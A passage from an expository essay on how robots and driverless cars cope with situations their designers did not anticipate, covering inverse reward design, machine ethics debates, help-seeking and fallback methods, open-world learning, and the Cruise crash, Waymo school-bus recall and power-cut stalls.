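Designers who specify goals through rewards have a similar problem. A reward function gives each outcome a number, and the robot tries to maximise the total. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer prefers, from the proxy reward that the robot optimises. It treats the true reward as too complex to write down exactly, so the designer has to supply an approximation.

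*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that robots should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target. She expects Rob to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice's reward does not cover, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

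Alice had no reason to mention lava, because there was none in the places she had in mind. In those places, a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. A robot that takes this into account can infer that the omission doesn't show whether she wants it to avoid lava.

#### The inference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in the training environment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate reward *w* is the true one is then

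P(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × *e*^(β *w*·*f*) / *Z*(*w*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each reward is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. *v* is the reward Alice wrote and *M* is the training environment. *f* lists the features Rob would encounter on average in *M* if it followed *v*, so *w*·*f* measures how good that behaviour is according to *w*. A higher β means that Alice is better at writing rewards. P(*w*) is the candidate's probability before Rob receives her reward. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, with the behaviour each would have produced.

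Suppose, for example, that Alice gives 10 points for reaching the target and takes off 1 point for each dirt square and 3 for each grass square. On her training map, Rob can reach the target by crossing six dirt squares or four grass squares. The dirt route scores 4 and the grass route −2, so Rob takes the dirt route. For simplicity, suppose also that β is 1 and that Alice could have written only one other reward, which would have sent Rob across the grass.

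If Alice meant exactly what she wrote, the chance that she would write it is *e*^4 / (*e*^4 + *e*^(−2)), or about 99.8%. The chance is the same if she also wanted to penalise lava by 100 points a square, because neither route contains any lava. If she minded grass by only half a point a square, the grass route would be worth 8 to her, and the chance that she would write a reward favouring dirt would be *e*^4 / (*e*^4 + *e*^8), or about 1.8%. If all three candidates were equally probable at first, the third is now about 55 times less probable than either of the others. Rob therefore has evidence that Alice minds grass by more than half a point a square, but still has none about whether she minds lava.

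#### Planning for the worst candidate

Rob must still choose a route without knowing what lava is worth. Suppose that on the new map it can cross two dirt squares and two lava squares, or go around the lava on six dirt squares. Three weights for lava are equally probable:

| Points per lava square | Route through lava | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −192 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| +100 | 208 | 4 |
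| Average score | 8 | 4 |
| Worst score | −192 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average goes through the lava, because the possible penalty and the possible bonus cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards from the distribution and choose the route whose worst score is highest:

chosen route = argmax over routes of (min over sampled *w* of *w*·features of the route).

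By this rule, Rob goes around.

They also tried choosing the worst candidate separately for each step of the route. This more cautious method worked better in their trials because the sample did not need to contain a single candidate that was pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point against which to judge each score. If the designers set the value of the starting position to zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is. The researchers got the best results by comparing each route with the robot's average behaviour in training. They suspected that this worked because the test maps closely resembled the training maps, so it may work less well in less familiar places.

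#### What the robot must be able to represent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained simulated robots on maps of dirt and grass, then tested them on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. Robots that used their method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In the simpler tests, the robots had a feature for lava from the start, which is unrealistic if nobody anticipated lava. In the harder tests, they received 50 numbers describing each square and no label for lava.

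The method still worked well when the reward depended directly on those numbers. Both kinds of robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the written reward depended on the labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The robot that used the new method had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels and also work out how uncertain to be about that sum. A robot that received only the labels would do even worse. If a car's software passes on nothing about a shopping trolley except the label "bicycle", uncertainty about the reward can't help the car tell the two apart.

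The method also assumes that at least one of the candidates is close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features. They point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would represent what Alice wants. They also assumed that designers make random errors, though a real designer may make the same mistake every time.

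*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes part of this restriction by allowing the true reward to take any form, provided that the robot can start with a probability for each possible reward and feasibly approximate the updated probabilities. But the written reward is still a weighted sum of features that the designers specified by hand or obtained from another learning method.

Designers can also learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a data set in which each entry contains two stretches of behaviour and a choice between them. A program then infers a proxy reward from the choices. Designers don't have to name everything they care about, but if none of the examples involves lava, the choices contain no direct evidence about it.

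Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. In an open world, most new things may be harmless, and a robot that avoids them all will take many needless detours. Caution will also help little when every route involves something unfamiliar, because every route may then have a terrible worst case.

### Explicit moral competence

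Scheutz proposes making robots explicit ethical agents, which represent moral considerations and reason about them. He thinks people handle dilemmas by weighing obligations, norms and values, often without precise numbers. They can also justify having broken a rule, as a carer might after giving a painkiller without the required permission. He argues that robots need a similar ability, starting with recognising when a situation raises a moral question.

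Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five elements:

| Element | What it involves |
|---|---|
| A system of norms | Concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, linked to broader principles and values |
| A moral vocabulary | Words for norms, violations and responses such as blame and forgiveness |
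| Moral cognition and affect | Detecting and judging violations, for example telling a shoplifter from someone who forgot she was wearing the shop's T-shirt |
| Moral decision and action | Choosing what to do within the limits that norms set |
| Moral communication | Expressing criticism, and explaining or justifying actions |

They doubt that a robot needs feelings to make moral judgments, though it may need to express concern for people to accept it.

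Scheutz and Malle had already begun adding a small part of this to their own robot software. The software compares each action in a planned sequence with a list of forbidden actions, which designers can change to suit the context. If it finds a match, it looks for a permitted alternative. If there is none, it uses a moral reasoning program, where one is installed, to determine whether not doing the forbidden action would be worse than doing it. If not, the sequence fails.

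This is close to Scheutz's repaired rule, but it adds a moral reasoner for cases where every option is forbidden. Deciding those cases is the hardest part, and Scheutz and Malle do not explain how the reasoner would do it.

Designers can forbid states as well as actions, because a bad result is often easier to specify than every action that could cause it. But the software must then determine whether reaching a goal would bring about a forbidden state, and without some limit this reasoning might never finish.

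Scheutz acknowledges that many questions remain unanswered, including how to detect a morally charged situation, how to choose among forbidden actions, how to include moral values in utility calculations and how to decide in time. Most of these are the same problems that the simpler repairs failed to solve. Moral competence, as he describes it, is therefore partly a name for an ability that would solve them.

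### Do norms have to be anticipated too?

Norms can cover some cases that nobody listed. *Feats without Heroes* (Scheutz and Arnold, 2016) suggests that norms are most useful when a robot lacks the time or information to calculate consequences. The paper represents a norm as a context that determines whether an action or state is obligatory or permitted. In one of its scenarios, a robot is repairing a road when a child runs in front of a speeding car. A norm that requires the robot to keep people safe doesn't specify how, so the robot could risk its own destruction to save the child even if no designer had listed that option.

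The robot still has to recognise that the norm applies. A vacuum cleaner with a norm against hurting animals but no category for animals will treat the cat's tail as before. A robot with a norm to comfort children may still rush to the crying doll. Norms help more in the underpass, where the robot has identified the man correctly and its only fault is that it ranks delivery time above his safety. In the earlier arithmetic, norms could lower *r*, the chance of choosing badly once something unanticipated has happened, but they do little to lower *q*, the chance of meeting something unanticipated.

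Designers or users must also decide which norms a robot has and which takes priority. Scheutz and Arnold concede that their approach does not settle either question. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes an experiment that illustrates the difficulty. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues programmed a robot to predict where other robots, standing in for people, were going and to block them from entering a dangerous area. When two of them headed for danger at once, the robot sometimes dithered between them, because its program included no way to choose which to save first.

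A robot could perhaps learn norms instead. Malle and Scheutz observe that people entering a new culture adjust their norms by noticing what others expect and punish. A robot could likewise take blame into account in later choices. This may work for low-stakes norms such as table manners, but a robot is blamed only after it violates a norm, which is too late if the first violation injures someone.

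Sharkey also discusses a program that Riedl and Harrison trained on stories collected from the public. It rewarded a simulated agent for following the steps in the stories, and the agent learned to obtain medicine legitimately instead of stealing it. The researchers chose the scenario and arranged the rewards, so the agent did not have to recognize that a new situation raised a moral question. A large language model might supply norms for a much wider range of situations, much as one supplied the fact that a dirty cup is unsuitable for water to the household robot. The model would still depend on an accurate description of the situation, and someone would have to decide what the robot should do when the norms conflict.

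Malle and Scheutz thought the necessary mastery of norms was within reach of the AI of 2015, especially for a manageable set of contexts such as care in an elderly person's home. They may well be right, but restricting the contexts makes the world less open, so success there would not show that a robot can be morally competent in an open world.

### The case against moral machines

Sharkey reviewed the working systems that researchers had described as ethical and found that each operated only in a narrow domain. Winfield's robots could keep others out of a dangerous area but could not handle a different kind of problem. She thought it clearer to call such robots safe than ethical. She argued that because these systems fall short of human moral competence, the responsible choice is to keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding, such as looking after children. Her review covered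 the systems of 2017, so we cannot infer from it how well later robots would do.

Her proposal works best for roles that obviously require moral judgment. Delivering parcels does not seem to require it, but the robot in the underpass still had to make a moral choice. One weakness of restricting robots by job is therefore that, as Scheutz claims, any ordinary decision can become morally charged.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply to this kind of argument by distinguishing a machine in a morally charged situation from a machine that people have given a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on the calls, but a human operator makes the decisions. They also see a tension in the case for moral machines. Consistent moral decisions are valuable only if someone knows the right answers in advance, yet supporters want these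 machines because nobody can predict the situations they will face. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study them.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects individual replies that do not all agree. Fabio Fossa objected that Corti, which is not autonomous and only supports a human decision, is a poor comparison. He wrote that designers could make autonomous machines freeze whenever a situation called for moral evaluation, but such machines would no longer work on their own and fewer people would want them. Ben Byford argued that a robot with only built-in safety features may fail to act in a situation that is ambiguous or not covered by its code, and that moral reasoning might help.

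Byford is right that safety features leave a gap, but moral reasoning will fill it only if the robot can represent what is new about the situation. Winfield's robot had more than a simple safety feature, and it still dithered in a case its program did not cover.

Alejandro Rosas thought designers could always build ethical behaviour, without explicit moral reasoning, into a robot that worked in a limited domain with a limited set of moral rules. He thought robots would need their own moral reasoning once they could learn about any domain and move around freely. This fits the distinction between closed and open worlds well, but it shows only that robots in open worlds would need such reasoning, not that anyone can supply it.

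Winfield agreed with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable. But he called their proposed moratorium premature, because in 2019 the only such agents were a few laboratory prototypes and commercial development had not begun. He also doubted that using them in the real world would be wise.

Adam Poulsen proposed combining both approaches, with built-in safety always taking priority over the robot's ethical decisions. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user take the controls because the user values independence, but takes them back if the user is about to hit something. This would prevent some bad moral reasoning from causing physical harm, but the wheelchair's moral reasoning also couldn't correct a mistake in its safety rule. If that rule makes the wheelchair stop for a pedestrian while it is crossing a tram line, it will stay on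 the tracks.

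## Stopping, asking for help and learning during operation

Stopping is sensible in most unfamiliar situations, although a wheelchair that stops on a tram line has followed a bad rule. Drivers who can't make out what is lying in the road usually slow down. The strongest practical reply to Scheutz is that a robot can likewise respond acceptably to something it hasn't anticipated, because a few general responses may suit almost anything. If so, *r*, the chance of choosing badly about something unanticipated, could be very small even if robots keep meeting such things.

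### General responses to the unexpected

Marron and colleagues think designers can prepare robots to handle surprises. They suggest rules in abstract terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for a particular machine. To slow down, a car on a motorway would reduce its speed, whereas a delivery vehicle in a factory could stop at once.

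The robot can also investigate. For example, the delivery vehicle blocked by an unknown object could search the internet for matching images and then gently prod the object. It may need an arm or an extra camera to do this, so its designers would have to pay for equipment that ordinary deliveries do not require.

A robot could also copy others. In Japan in 2011, motorists turned round and fled when a tsunami came towards them, and Marron and colleagues suppose that some had not seen the wave and were only following the cars ahead. Similarly, if a driverless car's lane is empty and the next one has a long queue, the car could infer that its own lane is probably blocked further on. Copying can mislead, though, because the queue may be waiting for a car park.

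If none of this works, the robot can ask for help. Its designers must decide who it should contact, what skills that person needs and what information to send. Marron and colleagues add that a robot should be able to accept help it has not asked for, because it may not detect that anything is wrong. A passer-by should be able to warn a driverless car of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to override its decisions. A printed sticker with the owner's details would help if the robot got stuck somewhere without a signal.

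These principles require some foresight, though much less than listing everything a robot might meet. If designers define danger as heat, loud noise and fast movement, a robot will not move away from a silent gas leak. Marron and colleagues ran no experiments, so their proposals are only as convincing as their examples.

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a default response that further reduces the foresight needed. The agent describes a new object as well as it can and chooses a response that fits the description. For instance, a car may wait for an unknown moving object to leave the road. If the car cannot describe the object at all, it slows down as soon as possible. This default requires no knowledge of the object, but the car must still detect that the object is unfamiliar, which perception software often fails to do.

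### What a good response requires

Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, set a higher standard. They consider three kinds of situation outside an agent's design scope, the range of conditions its designers assumed. A car trained at ordinary speeds may have to drive at well over 100 mph, where it understands the scene but cannot choose an action with confidence. A camera system never trained on snow may receive useful images but lack the features to interpret them. A car near a volcano may have sensors that cannot distinguish lava from rock, so it will steer around both in the same way. Wray and colleagues accept that an agent can do little in the last case.

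They list eight requirements for a good response:

| Requirement | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Survival | Generally avoid catastrophic outcomes, without relying on repeated failures to learn how |
| Irreversibility | Act sensibly although it cannot undo what it does |
| Scale | Handle long tasks with many goals, some of which conflict |
| Partial view | Cope with sensors that show only part of the situation |
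| Open world | Learn new strategies and change old ones |
| Timing | React fast when it must, and take longer when it can |
| Perseverance | Cope on the first encounter and keep pursuing its mission |
| Improvement | Do better after only a few encounters |

A fixed fallback does badly by this standard. Wray and colleagues discuss a drone that abandons its mission and returns to base when it meets something outside its design scope. It will do the same next time because it has learned nothing. Its survival also depends on the designers' assumptions about when to turn back and whether the way home is safe.

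Many robots look for a new plan until a time limit expires, then fall back on stopping or some other default action. Wray and colleagues think this comes close to meeting the requirements, but they object that designers set the limit in advance. Three seconds of planning may be too long when a lorry is approaching and needlessly short in an empty corridor.

Whether this is a serious objection depends on what counts as inadequate. In Scheutz's broad sense, a drone that gives up a delivery it could have completed has made an inadequate decision. Someone who worries only about injuries may find that decision acceptable. Perseverance and improvement mostly affect how useful a robot is, and a robot can fail at both without hurting anyone.

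Wray and colleagues propose a solution based on psychological theories of how people assess situations. The robot would make quick, general judgements about how new, urgent and controllable its situation is, and use them to choose between acting at once and thinking further. They have not built such a system. The judgements would depend on accurate perception, since a robot that mistakes lava for rock will judge its situation to be familiar and not urgent.

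### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a hard test of the idea that a robot can simply stop. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. They reconstructed what the taxi did:

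1. The taxi braked but still hit the woman, who ended up underneath it.
2. It came to a stop.
3. Its software registered a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the side of the car.
4. For a collision of that type, the software's response was to pull over out of traffic, so the taxi set off again.
5. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to nearly 8 mph.
6. It then stopped for good, because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others and the software treated this as a fault.

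The wheel spinning on the woman's leg triggered a fault signal, without which the taxi could have gone on for as much as 100 feet. The software ended the dragging without ever registering a person under the car, so the stop was partly luck. The woman survived with severe injuries.

A camera on the left of the taxi had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

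Pulling over was a reasonable fallback for many collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. The designers had provided different responses to different types of collision, but they had not planned adequately for a person trapped beneath the car whom the software was no longer tracking. People do get trapped under cars, so this event, like the one in Tempe, was easy to foresee.

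A more cautious general rule would have prevented the dragging by keeping the taxi where it was after any impact that might have involved a person, until a human had checked the scene. But the same rule would keep a car on a level crossing after a minor collision, much like the wheelchair on the tram line.

### Moving back towards the familiar

Robots could also work out an emergency response at the time instead of using one that designers chose earlier. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, tried this with a simulated car. They used a neural network that compresses each camera image and then rebuilds it. The network learned from ordinary driving, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The error for an image with *P* pixel values is

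error = (1/*P*) × the sum of (camera value − rebuilt value)² over all of them.

The system forecasts this error a short way ahead by extending its recent trend. If the forecast stays above a threshold, the system takes control from the normal driving software. It then tries a series of actions, choosing each one based on the results so far, to make the error fall or at least rise more slowly. Turning away from a strange object lowers the error because the view becomes more ordinary. If the car can't get round the object, braking makes the error grow more slowly.

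The car took under two seconds and about 30 measurements to find a way to avoid objects it had not seen in training. That is impressive for a method with no model of the object, but a car at 30 mph travels about 27 metres in two seconds.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that familiar surroundings are safer. A pavement full of pedestrians may look more ordinary than an overturned trailer, but the car should not steer towards the pedestrians. The assumption would also have been little use to the Cruise taxi after the collision, because a forward camera would presumably have shown an ordinary street while the woman lay under the car. Wray and colleagues point out that any method that steers an agent towards familiar states will sometimes fail, because a robot that has burned fuel or broken something cannot return to its earlier state.

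### Knowing when to ask

A person who could see the scene might have told the Cruise taxi to stay still, but the robot has to ask at the right times. If it asks too rarely, it will make avoidable mistakes, and if it asks too often, it might as well be under remote control. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that lets designers set this balance and gives a statistical guarantee about the result.

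In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A large language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The system then labels the options with letters and asks the model which one is correct. It uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

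These probabilities are unreliable because language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, which uses the model's record on past cases to decide how many options to keep. Designers collect calibration scenarios and label the correct option in each. The score for a scenario is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly.

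Suppose there are 99 calibration scenarios and the designers want the robot to succeed at least 90% of the time. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which might be 0.8. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 90%, only that option can remain and the robot goes ahead.

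The reason this works is simple. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, and the correct option is then among those the robot keeps. Hence

P(the correct option is kept) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the failure rate that the designers will accept, here 10%. If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the correct option is missing. The guarantee holds however poor the model's confidence estimates are. A worse model just makes the robot ask more often.

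This calculation averages over every calibration set the designers might have drawn. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a stricter calculation, which gives 99% assurance that the particular set they drew is good enough. They also extended the method to multi-step tasks, in which each action changes what the robot encounters next. They scored each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. In experiments on simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10–24% less human help than the alternatives.

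#### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. If a new scenario is unlike them, its score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking and may well fall near the top.

Suppose the designers calibrated the robot on ordinary bowls, and a guest leaves a ceramic bowl with a thin metal rim on the counter. The object detector reports "ceramic bowl", and the language model gives 97% to microwaving it. The other options, including "not listed here", share the remaining 3%, so they all fall below the 20% cut-off and the robot microwaves the bowl without asking. KnowNo measures uncertainty about which action to choose given a description of the scene, and here that description omits the metal rim.

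Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over scenarios. If one scenario in 100 contains something strange, a robot could fail in every strange scenario and still succeed 90% of the time overall. A guarantee for strange scenarios would require calibrating on enough of them separately, but designers rarely have many examples of things they did not anticipate.

Asking for help is still useful, because ambiguous instructions are common and KnowNo handles them well. But KnowNo's guarantee covers only uncertainty that resembles past uncertainty, so it can't bound *r* for things that are really new.

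### When every robot asks at once

A robot that asks for help also needs someone who is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as one where every driver stops and takes turns. Waymo said a few days later that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But sometimes a car sent staff a request to confirm its choice before it moved off. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

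A single taxi that waits at a dark junction until a person has checked the scene does little harm, and Waymo had adopted these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The designers had anticipated dead traffic lights but had not prepared adequately for so many at once.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes one minute. The staff then receive about 100 requests an hour, which two people can barely handle and five can handle comfortably. If a power cut makes all 1,000 cars ask at once, five people need 200 minutes to answer them, so the last car waits more than three hours.

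Staffing for average demand works only if robots need help at unrelated times, but robots that run the same software tend to need it at the same time. A company could keep many more staff on call, or let its cars continue without confirmation when the risk is low. Waymo chose something like the second option, and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

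### Learning from what went wrong

A robot that stops or asks for help whenever it encounters something new will keep doing so until its software changes. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (Alexis, 2020) suggests that robots may have to learn gradually from experience if engineers cannot build in a fixed set of abilities that covers every situation.

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an agent whose expertise works in a certain range of surroundings. When those surroundings change suddenly and without warning, its performance drops. The agent must then learn, from limited experience, when the change happened and what revised expertise would make its performance acceptable again.

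Langley describes an underwater vehicle, designed for shallow coastal water, that enters an unfamiliar region. Kelp fouls its propellers, a current pushes it off course, and chemicals from a volcanic vent damage its batteries. He argues that the vehicle must be able to carry out its mission, compare what happens with what it predicted, work out which part of its knowledge is at fault, and repair that part. If it keeps veering to the right, for instance, the cause might be a cross-current or a bent propeller, and each needs a different correction.

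He restricts the problem to changes that are reasonably stable. This makes sense, since a robot gains nothing by learning about a current that will be gone in a minute. But many of the events that worry Scheutz happen once and are over in seconds. If a robot runs over a cat, what it learns may protect other cats but comes too late for that one.

#### Experiments with sudden changes

Langley drew on plans for SAIL-ON, a DARPA research programme on novelty. He predicted that agents would recover more easily from changes to objects than from changes to how things interact. He also expected a change that affected everything, such as thicker seawater, to do more damage at first but to be easier to learn about, because the agent would find evidence of it everywhere.

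*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz co-authored and DARPA also partly funded, defines novelty much as *NovelGym* later did, but also requires that the novelty block the agent's plan. The agent can still find a plan, but one of the actions in it fails to have the expected effect.

The system was tested in a simple simulated world based on the game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 12 by 12 squares, and the agent's task is to make a pogo stick from wood and rubber. After a sudden change, an action in the agent's plan stops working. For example, the agent may no longer be able to break a tree without an axe.

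The agent then experiments. It gets 1,000 points for reaching a state from which its old plan can continue, loses 350 for entering a state from which it can't reach the goal, and loses 1 for every other step. It favours new actions and the action that failed, on the assumption that these are related to the problem. Once it has learned a solution, it stores the solution as a replacement for the failed action and returns to its plan.

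The table compares one version of RAPid-Learn with the faster of two methods that retrain an existing agent. Success rates come from trials run after the agents had adapted.

| Change | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | Success | Retraining: steps to adapt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 | 95% | Never settled on a solution | – |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire; tools in hand | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
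| Trees need an axe, which the agent must fetch | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| Crafting table is on fire and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| Trees yield planks by scraping, not logs | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

RAPid-Learn adapted 10 to 44 times faster wherever both methods found a solution. Its final performance was not always better, as the last row shows, although another version of it reached 96% on that task. The results are good evidence that an agent can recover from a change nobody described to it, and that it recovers much faster if it keeps most of its old knowledge.

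They are weaker evidence about robots. If each step took a real robot one second, the easiest of these changes would take about 40 minutes to learn and the hardest about eight hours. The simulated agent also starts afresh after each attempt. It learns which mistakes are irreversible partly by making them, after which it loses 350 points and gets another tree. Learning this way conflicts directly with the first two requirements of Wray and colleagues.

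A system that learns only when a novelty blocks its plan also misses some of the worst cases. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs over a cat's tail still cleans the floor as expected, so nothing triggers learning. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their system handles only changes that make a plan fail, and they leave real robots, where each attempt costs more, to future work.

Other systems first identify the type of novelty, then choose between responses such as replanning and updating the world model. Wray and colleagues consider these systems much closer to a solution than most, but note that the choice ignores urgency. A new obstacle would get the same response whether it was a mile away or a metre away.

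### Does learning make matters worse?

Scheutz argued that learning can add to the problem, because a robot's later behaviour then depends on experiences its designers did not choose. His work on RAPid-Learn suggests he accepts some learning by robots. Whether he is right about the danger depends a great deal on who checks what a robot has learned before the robot acts on it.

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning* describes agents that learn on the job, without engineers. In one example, a car asks its passenger, "what is that black thing in front?" The passenger replies that it is tar, and the car remembers this. If the black thing is actually a deep puddle, the car has learned something false, and no engineer has had a chance to notice.

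Learning to handle rare situations can make a robot worse at common ones. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 involves a fallen scooter, and that a robot gets half of these wrong. Learning cuts this to one in 20, but it also makes the robot mishandle one in 10,000 of the ordinary decisions it used to get right. The robot's bad decisions rise from 0.5 to about 1.05 in every 10,000, roughly double, because ordinary decisions are so much more common than those involving scooters.

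RAPid-Learn reduces this risk by attaching each new skill to the action that failed and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. Even so, one repair led to another failure. After the agent learned to get rubber from the new kind of tree, the next action in its plan failed because it could not break that tree for wood, so it had to learn a second solution.

Engineers can prevent many such mistakes by collecting failures, changing the software and testing the new version before they release it. They can rerun thousands of ordinary situations and reject an update that makes the robot worse at them. This way, the designers keep most of the control that Scheutz says they give up. They cannot test the update on situations nobody has recorded or imagined, so it may still fail in some of them, but that was also true of the original software.

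Tested updates are slower than learning on the job. If a fleet meets a hazard once a month and an update takes three months, the robots will meet the hazard about three more times before the update arrives. A robot that learns on the job might improve by its second encounter, but the other robots would not unless it shared what it had learned. Learning on the job is probably worth the risk for harmless novelties, such as the layout of a new kitchen. For anything that can injure people, it seems better for the robot to fall back on cautious behavior while engineers prepare an update.

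Neither kind of learning helps a robot the first time it encounters something, unless lessons from something similar carry over. Scheutz's argument therefore still holds for robots that learn, but his warning applies mainly to those that learn without checks.

#### Limits on what a robot may learn

Some robots are useful only if they learn on the job, for example by adapting to one household's habits. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, consider robots capable of open-ended learning, which can set themselves goals and acquire skills that no designer chose. They argue that nobody can fully anticipate what such a robot will learn, even if it has a definite purpose. They conclude that some of its behaviour will conflict with human values whatever its designers do, and that the sensible aim is to make the remaining risk acceptable.

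They mean by this that the possible harm has credible limits, that there is a public justification for imposing the risk on the people who bear it, and that the judgement can still be revised. They compare this to a playground, where children will sometimes fall but the builders can make sure they do not fall far or land on concrete.

They propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities, so that a robot that cannot see does not have eyes. Experts then decide where it may work and in what role. Next, it learns in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where staff can watch it, gradually widen the area it works in and phase out behaviour they find harmful or inconvenient. The remaining behaviours form an "authorized envelope", the set that the robot is allowed to learn once it enters private homes.

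This is a useful compromise between unchecked learning and no learning. It lets some surprises happen where trained people can deal with them, much as Schiaffonati recommended for rescue robots. But van Lier and colleagues do not explain how designers would confine a learning system to the envelope or say who would oversee the stages.

The envelope also comes from experience in one kind of place. Hospital staff may have had no reason to stop a robot from learning to open low cupboards, but in a house, that habit could give a toddler access to bleach. A strict envelope could also rule out the right response to something new. Museum staff would probably train a robot out of tugging at people's clothes, but tugging might be the only way for it to wake a deaf owner during a house fire at night.

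## What driverless taxis show about how often this happens

Experiments can only hint at how often robots mishandle unanticipated things in ordinary use. Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of robots working in an open environment, and almost all of the useful data comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Tesla and Zoox have yet to match its scale, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports. The lack of uniform standards also makes it hard to compare companies' figures, according to academic specialists cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

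Much of what we know about Waymo's failures comes from recalls. American law requires a vehicle maker to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, when it finds a safety defect, even one it has already fixed. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a May 2025 recall of software that had sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates. This led to at least seven low-speed crashes, in which no one was injured. Waymo had updated all the affected cars months before it filed the recall.

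The filings are useful because they often describe what a car had detected as well as what it did. But Waymo writes them, so they give the company's account of its own mistakes.

### School buses

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The car had come out of a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it, according to a letter from NHTSA. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

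Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software released that August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and set off again to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing.

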